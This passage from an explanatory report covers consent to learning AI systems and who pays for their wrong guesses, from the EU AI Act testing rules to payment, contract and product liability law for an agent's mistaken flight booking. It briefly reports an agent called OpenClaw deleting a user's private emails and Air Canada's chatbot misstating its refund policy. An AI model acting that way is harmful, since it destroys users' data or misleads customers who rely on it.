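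At home, the people affected are easier to identify, but they may disagree. Mollen describes couples in live-in laboratories where one partner wants to withdraw and the other wants to stay. The partner who wants to leave has to persuade the other, move out alone or stay in the experiment. A carer who lives with a feeding robot could face a milder version of this problem, since the user's consent doesn't cover the carer's extra cleaning.

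The maker can ask carers and household members for consent separately and let them pause the learning too, as long as pausing doesn't cut off help that the user needs. The maker can't ask strangers on a pavement, so the defensible rule for them is probably that exploration mustn't make them noticeably less safe than they would be around a machine that wasn't exploring, and that a public authority should check this.

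### Practical forms of consent

Limits set by the user come closest to consent to a range of actions, and they have been used the most. The users of LookOut and PrioriTouch and the woman treated for facial pain all set or adjusted some kind of limit while a system was learning. But the researchers measured results such as pain relief and comfort, not whether people understood what they had agreed to.

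With a visible learning period, users know when the device is trying things out. The exoskeleton sessions in effect had one, because wearers knew they were comparing gaits and each session ended. A product could do the same by announcing two weeks of experiments and then keeping the best settings, but it would have to announce another period when the user's needs changed. No study seems to compare announced learning periods with continuous learning.

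A switch for exploration would let the user stop the experiments and keep the service. Bianchi's film recommender had an adjustable setting of this kind, but no user operated it in the tests. EU law requires the largest online platforms to offer recommendations that aren't based on profiling, but choosing these turns off personalisation, not necessarily exploration. The switch's wording also matters. *Predictive Response Optimization* mentions a study by Bilogrevic and colleagues that inferred consent from users having turned on a setting called "Make searches and browsing better". Few people who turned it on can have expected to join a study.

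Consent would be clearer with two settings, one for trying uncertain actions on the user and one for using the results to help others. Many people might turn both off while still benefiting from what the service learns from others, which would leave it learning from a small, unrepresentative group of volunteers.

Renewed consent means asking again when something important changes. Some medical research projects use a version called dynamic consent, in which participants review and change their permissions online. A learning device could ask again before it widened its limits, tried a new kind of action or shared data with a new company. Asking every week would probably lead people to approve automatically, as permission requests do. Researchers don't seem to have tested renewed consent with devices that learn preferences.

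A reset lets the user start again. TikTok introduced one for its main feed in 2023, and Instagram began testing one in 2024. The best evidence is about smaller corrections. In a 2024 study, Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated YouTube accounts to watch many videos on one topic and then try to get rid of the resulting recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of them from the home page on average, but had little effect on the suggestions next to videos. The researchers also surveyed 300 American users and found that 44% didn't know the button existed, so even a control that works well can fail to help a large share of users.

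Resetting a personal profile usually doesn't remove what a shared model has learned from that person. It also discards what the system learned while the user put up with its wrong guesses. For an exoskeleton, restoring last week's settings would often be more useful than starting over.

Telling people about an experiment in advance would sometimes spoil it. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests explaining the experiment to them at the end in such cases. That is reasonable when testing the wording of a health message, but a later explanation does not replace consent if the experiment could have hurt someone.

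### The EU's rules for real-world testing

The EU's AI Act requires consent for some experiments that companies could otherwise run under their terms of service. Articles 60 and 61 cover tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes for trying out products under a regulator's supervision. Mollen's list of the main conditions includes informed consent, extra protection for vulnerable people, deletion of personal data after someone withdraws, and a testing plan that the provider registers and submits to the authorities.

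The authority must approve the plan, but silence for 30 days generally counts as approval. A test may last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six. Participants must hear beforehand what inconvenience to expect, how long the test will last and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and without being disadvantaged, which is close to the right Mollen defends. Police forces can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the test has no negative effect on the people involved.

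The Act also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That is possible for a rejected job application but not for a painful pulse from a nerve stimulator.

Under the Act, these articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for some and August 2028 for others. The proposal didn't postpone the testing rules, so the testing rules appear to apply in late 2026.

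These articles would help few of the users described so far. As adopted in 2024, they cover systems for purposes such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, while medical devices fall under the separate rules on clinical studies. The Commission's proposal would extend the articles to more kinds of product. But they apply only to temporary tests before a system goes on sale, so they don't give people a right to refuse or withdraw if an exoskeleton or shopping agent keeps experimenting after they have bought it.

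## Who compensates a user for a wrong guess?

A user whose shopping agent buys the wrong thing has to seek compensation under payment, contract and product liability law, most of which was written before such agents existed.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book "a convenient flight" to a cousin's wedding in Chicago for up to $500, and lets it pay without checking back. The user has always taken the cheapest fare, so the agent buys a $420 non-refundable ticket for a flight that lands on Saturday morning, three hours before the ceremony. The user would have paid $60 more to arrive on Friday night, and now has to buy another ticket.

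Writers on agent payments use similar examples. In *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, Umoh describes a non-refundable flight booked within budget but for the wrong date. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a ruined family holiday. The user had authorised every payment, and every merchant had delivered what the agent ordered.

Such cases are probably still rare. Fortune (2026) reported in April that few people were using agents to buy things, and some products still require approval for every payment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published in November, describes a wallet that requires a security check, such as a fingerprint scan, for each purchase. But Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Some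 tools already buy without a final check. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* describes an Amazon tool that buys a product once its price drops low enough.

### The airline

The airline could fix the mistake most easily, but it sold the flight that the agent ordered. US rules have long required airlines either to hold a fare without payment for 24 hours or to allow free cancellation within 24 hours, if the customer books directly with the airline at least a week before departure. If the airline offers free cancellation and the user notices the Saturday arrival on the evening of the booking, they lose nothing. An agent that sends the itinerary immediately therefore protects its user better than one that mentions the booking a week later.

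After that, the user would have to show that the contract doesn't bind them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, makes this difficult. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts for someone without a person reviewing what it does, and it allows such programs to form contracts that no human knows about. Under the drafters' comments, the program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. So the agent can commit the user to paying for a ticket they have never seen.

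Section 10 of the act has an exception that lets an individual undo a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. This protects someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page.

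It doesn't fit the Chicago flight well, because the user's agent, not the user, dealt with the airline's system and probably clicked through a confirmation page. The user could argue that their mistake was giving a vague instruction to the provider's agent, which offered no chance to correct it. Even if a court accepted that, the user might be able to undo only their dealings with the provider, not the $420 payment to the airline.

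For other errors, the act defers to the ordinary law of mistake. If only one side was mistaken, it can usually cancel only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An airline might suspect a mistake if one traveller ordered 200 seats, but it can't tell that someone wanted to arrive a day earlier.

In the EU, consumers usually have 14 days to return goods bought online, but this right doesn't cover passenger transport. A user there loses little if an AI agent buys the wrong kettle, but may bear the whole loss if it books the wrong flight.

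### When a company's chatbot misleads a customer

The airline is in a weaker position if its own software caused the mistake. In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

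Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt, who had no reason to check one part of its website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

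*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a false statement of fact, whereas the Chicago traveller's agent misjudged what its user would find convenient. The case would help the traveller if the airline's chatbot had wrongly described the ticket as refundable. It might also support a claim against the agent's provider if the agent had wrongly reported that the flight arrived on Friday. Other courts don't have to follow the case, even in Canada, because it's a small-claims decision.

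### The bank or card issuer

In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers pay for unauthorised electronic transfers, including debit card transactions, and Regulation Z does the same for credit cards. Under the definition quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Unauthorized Transactions and Error Resolution Procedures*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

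The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes official comments on both rules. Under its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker access to an account is "fully liable" if that person exceeds their authority. *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* treats credit cards in much the same way. If you lend your brother a card to buy milk and he buys a television, you owe the money. The Chicago traveller has an even weaker case, because the agent stayed within its budget and booked the kind of thing it was meant to.

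The traveller could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to an AI agent, because software isn't a family member or a co-worker, and Regulation E, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. This argument probably fails, though the official comments don't mention AI agents. If the agent is only a tool, the traveller used it to initiate the payment, so the payment was authorised. If the company behind the agent counts as the person who paid, the traveller gave that company access, so the exclusion would apply.

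Some agents pay with a substitute card number, or token, and never receive the real one. This reduces the risk of theft but probably doesn't affect who pays for a misunderstanding, since the CFPB's definition of an access device includes codes and any other means of access to an account.

A user may lose less money when a criminal takes over the agent than when the agent misunderstands them. Both regulations treat a payment as unauthorised if someone obtained the card through fraud, and a credit card holder then owes at most $50.

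Credit card users can also dispute a charge for something the merchant didn't deliver as agreed and, within limits, raise a complaint about the merchant against the card issuer. Neither right seems to help here, because the airline will provide the flight it sold. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute.

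Banks can offer customers more protection than the law requires. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that an agreement with a customer can reduce the customer's liability for unauthorised transfers but can't raise it above the legal limit. The OCC, which supervises national banks, lists "zero-liability" policies as an optional extra. But those policies too cover only unauthorised transactions, so they don't cover a purchase that the user authorised the agent to make.

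### Protection for instructions but not for taste

American Express has promised to go further in *The next generation of commerce*. Its terms cover purchases on US cards by agents that are registered with the company and send it a record of what the cardholder approved. If a purchase doesn't match that record, the company will refund the full amount and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. The cardholder must first try to return the purchase, if possible.

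If the user had approved the instruction "arrive on Friday", this protection would probably cover the $420. If the instruction had been "a convenient flight", American Express could refuse, because under its terms claims may fail when the request is subjective (the terms' examples are "best" and "really nice"). Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error* illustrates the protection with a request for a "quiet hotel room under $250", for which the agent books a room beside a busy street. The price limit is easy to verify, but a claim about the noise might fail.

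The limit is understandable, because an insurer can't pay everyone who says afterwards that they wanted something better. But it means the protection mostly covers agents that disobey instructions. Online preference learning is supposed to spare users from spelling everything out, so a user who relies on it may have nothing in the record to support a claim.

Sources also differ on whether the protection is available yet. When American Express published the terms in April 2026, it described the protection as coming "in the future". Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November, lists it as currently available. The protection may have started between those dates, but a cardholder should check before relying on it.

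Other companies have focused on preventing mistakes. Umoh reports that Mastercard's technology chief wants to know which agent is buying, who authorized it and what it may buy, and wants a human to be able to refuse a purchase. KSL reports that Visa is building spending limits and approval controls. It also reports that several large banks have warned customers that the customers may have to pay when an agent misunderstands them. Kiplinger relays advice to give an agent its own bank account with a small balance. The user still bears any loss, but the small balance limits it.

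ChatGPT Wallet leaves returns to the merchant and keeps the card's existing protections for disputes such as defective goods, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised. The record helps the user if the agent then buys a different flight, but it's evidence against them if they approved the Saturday flight without noticing the date. People who approve many requests are likely to miss such details.

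### The agent's provider

The agent itself can't pay because AI systems have no legal personhood in the United States, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Responsibility has to fall on a user, a developer or some other person or organisation.

A human travel agent who booked Saturday after a client asked for Friday would normally have to compensate the client for the loss, because someone acting for another person has a duty to follow instructions and take reasonable care. It isn't settled whether a company that runs an AI agent owes its users the same duty. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects courts to draw on the law of agency, product liability and negligence. A California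 law in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. That rules out a defence like Air Canada's, but the user still has to show that the company is liable.

US courts generally don't allow negligence or product liability claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. A provider's terms can also limit compensation. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 offered the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the past 12 months. A free user with a valid claim for $420 could have recovered at most $100. Most people wouldn't pursue a dispute over such a sum.

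EU law requires a digital service to perform as consumers can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the user can have it put right, pay a reduced price or end the contract. A price reduction could mean a refund of part of the subscription, but whether the provider also owes the price of a flight the AI booked on a wrong guess depends on each country's law.

Using an agent may also weaken a user's position with a merchant that bans agents. In March 2026, a US court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts, even though the customers had given permission. The case has gone to an appeals court. An airline with a similar ban might be less willing to refund a ticket that an agent bought.

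A New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. This is one official's opinion rather than a rule, and it wouldn't clearly cover an agent that followed a vague instruction badly.

### Insurers

Ordinary travel insurance covers listed events such as illness, not a badly chosen flight. Some US policies let travellers cancel for any reason. These typically return 50–75% of the price if the traveller buys the policy soon after booking and cancels at least two days before departure. At 75%, the Chicago user would get back $315, minus the extra premium. Providers can insure themselves against claims over AI errors, but this helps the user only if the provider owes the user compensation.

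An insurer or provider could spread the loss at little cost to each user. If one booking in 200 goes wrong and each mistake costs $420, a guarantee would cost $2.10 per booking, plus administration. Without a guarantee, the user whose booking goes wrong pays the full $420.

### When a learning product injures someone

The law does much more for people with physical injuries. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires a manufacturer to pay for certain kinds of damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products generally stay under a 1985 directive. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity.

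A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after the product goes on sale. An ability to learn doesn't make a product defective in itself, but according to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour does harm.

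Suppose an exoskeleton sold in 2027 learns after six months to take a longer step, and its wearer falls and breaks a wrist. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. The manufacturer might have a stronger case for using it if the device learned entirely offline and the manufacturer couldn't update it. The manufacturer may also be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict that defence.

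Users who agree to experiments keep this protection, because a contract can't exclude liability under the directive. According to the preamble, a manufacturer can't escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts must also consider the particular needs of the people a product is meant for, so a washing robot for people who can't move away from it has to be safe for them, not only for the healthy volunteers who tested it.

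The directive also covers a small part of the harm caused by caution. Courts must consider, among other things, whether a product designed to prevent damage failed to do so. For example, the wearer of an exoskeleton sold to prevent falls may have a claim if a conservative default lets them fall.

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the manufacturer holds the records of what the device learned. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely.

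### Which losses have a remedy

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, a purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability, so the Chicago traveller would have no claim under it. If an agent deleted someone's private emails, as OpenClaw did with Summer Yue's inbox, the data rule might apply, unless the software was covered by the open-source exemption or the person could restore the emails for free.

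| Loss | Example | EU directive | Usual position in the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical injury | An exoskeleton's new gait makes its wearer fall | Covered if a defect caused it | The wearer can sue, but federal law blocks many claims over the most strictly regulated devices |
| Damage to property | A feeding robot spills a drink on a personal laptop | Covered if a defect caused it | The owner can sue |
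| Money only | An agent books the wrong flight | Not covered | The user depends on contracts, refunds and voluntary protection |
| Discomfort without injury | A wearer tries 30 gaits and dislikes most of them | Not covered | A claim is unlikely to succeed |
| Time, effort or help withheld | A user answers questions all through a meal | Not covered, except in rare cases | Practically no remedy |

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court decided that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the safety of medical devices that went through the FDA's strictest approval process. A patient with a brain stimulator approved this way may therefore have no claim over its design, while someone hurt by a less strictly regulated device often has one.

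People injured in a study may have separate protection. EU countries must have systems, such as insurance, to compensate people injured in clinical studies of medical devices. US federal rules do not generally require compensation, but if a study involves more than minimal risk, researchers must tell participants beforehand whether compensation is available.

A single event can fall under several rows of the table. If a feeding robot misjudges a bite and the user chokes, the user may be compensated for medical bills and lost earnings. If the same robot drops food at every meal for a month, nobody owes the user anything for the cold meals, or the carer for the cleaning. Most of the losses users bear in the studies described earlier are small and frequent like these, and the law mostly provides no compensation for them.

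### Why the provider should pay

The best argument for making providers pay is that they control how much the system explores and when it asks. Suppose that answering a question about a flight takes $2 worth of the user's time, and a wrong booking costs them $420. By Horvitz's reasoning, the agent should book without asking only if it's more than 99.5% sure. But if a wrong booking costs the provider only $20 in lost business, and each question costs it $1 because some people give up on the booking, the provider is better off not asking once the agent is more than 95% sure. At 97% confidence, its agent will book without asking, which costs the user $12.60 on average, compared with $2 for answering the question.

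If the provider had to refund the flight, its threshold would rise to about 99.8%. It would then ask slightly more often than is ideal, but the result would be much closer to what the user would choose.

Wagman, who runs an AI company, suggests deciding in advance who pays, for example by asking who can prevent the harm most cheaply. The article compares this with the switch to chip cards, when the card industry made whichever party hadn't adopted chips pay for certain fraud losses. This gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A provider that had to pay for wrong flights would likewise have a reason to check arrival times against the wedding date.

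The provider also gains from what it learns. When the Chicago user complains, the provider can find out that people who want cheap fares still want to arrive early for weddings, and can sell a better service to everyone else. Refunding the ticket would give some of that gain to the person whose loss produced it. This resembles the earlier proposal to pay people for trying uncertain options, except that only people whose trial went badly would get the money.

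One objection is that most of the benefit may go to later users rather than to the provider, but those users help to pay if the provider adds $2.10 to the price of each booking. A harder objection is that providers would have a financial reason to avoid customers whose wishes are difficult to predict. People with unusual needs already get more wrong guesses, and a company that had to give refunds for wrong guesses could charge these customers more or turn them away. A rule that made providers pay would therefore work better if it also required them to offer everyone the same guarantee at the same price.

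Liability could also make providers too cautious. Suppose the agent can't reach the user, a correct booking saves them effort worth $50, and a wrong one costs them $420. The agent should book if it's more than 89% sure. But a provider that earns $3 from a correct booking and has to refund the $420 for a wrong one would want the agent to be more than 99% sure. If the agent's confidence falls between those figures, the user misses a booking that was worth the risk, and nobody compensates them.

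### Why the user should bear some of the loss

The user knew about the wedding and could have written "arrive on Friday". If users never lost anything from wrong guesses, they would have less reason to give clear instructions. Some would also claim that the agent had misunderstood them when they had changed their minds, and a provider often couldn't tell which had happened.

Users can't foresee which details an agent will get wrong. Someone who had to list every preference about times, seats, bags and connections might as well book the flight themselves. Some users also find it laborious to write instructions, and others don't know what they want until they see a poor choice. A good human assistant would ask about the arrival time before booking a non-refundable flight to a wedding.

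Wagman's test suggests that who should pay for the flight depends on what the user and the agent told each other. If the user asked for Friday and the agent booked Saturday, the provider should pay. If the agent clearly showed that the flight would land three hours before the ceremony and the user approved it, the user should pay. If neither mentioned the arrival time, the provider should usually bear most of the loss, because its agent could have asked a question that took a few seconds to answer.

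The user could still pay a small fixed share, such as the first $50, which is also the most a cardholder can owe for unauthorised credit card use. That would discourage false claims and give people a reason to be clear. The share would need a yearly limit, though. Otherwise, someone with unusual needs whose agent made ten expensive mistakes a year would pay $500, while most people paid nothing.

Refunds don't suit very small losses, such as a dropped piece of banana, because claiming one takes more effort than the loss is worth. A provider could instead charge less while a system is still learning. Researchers often pay volunteers to spend an hour comparing exoskeleton gaits, but customers who make the same comparisons at home have to pay for the device.
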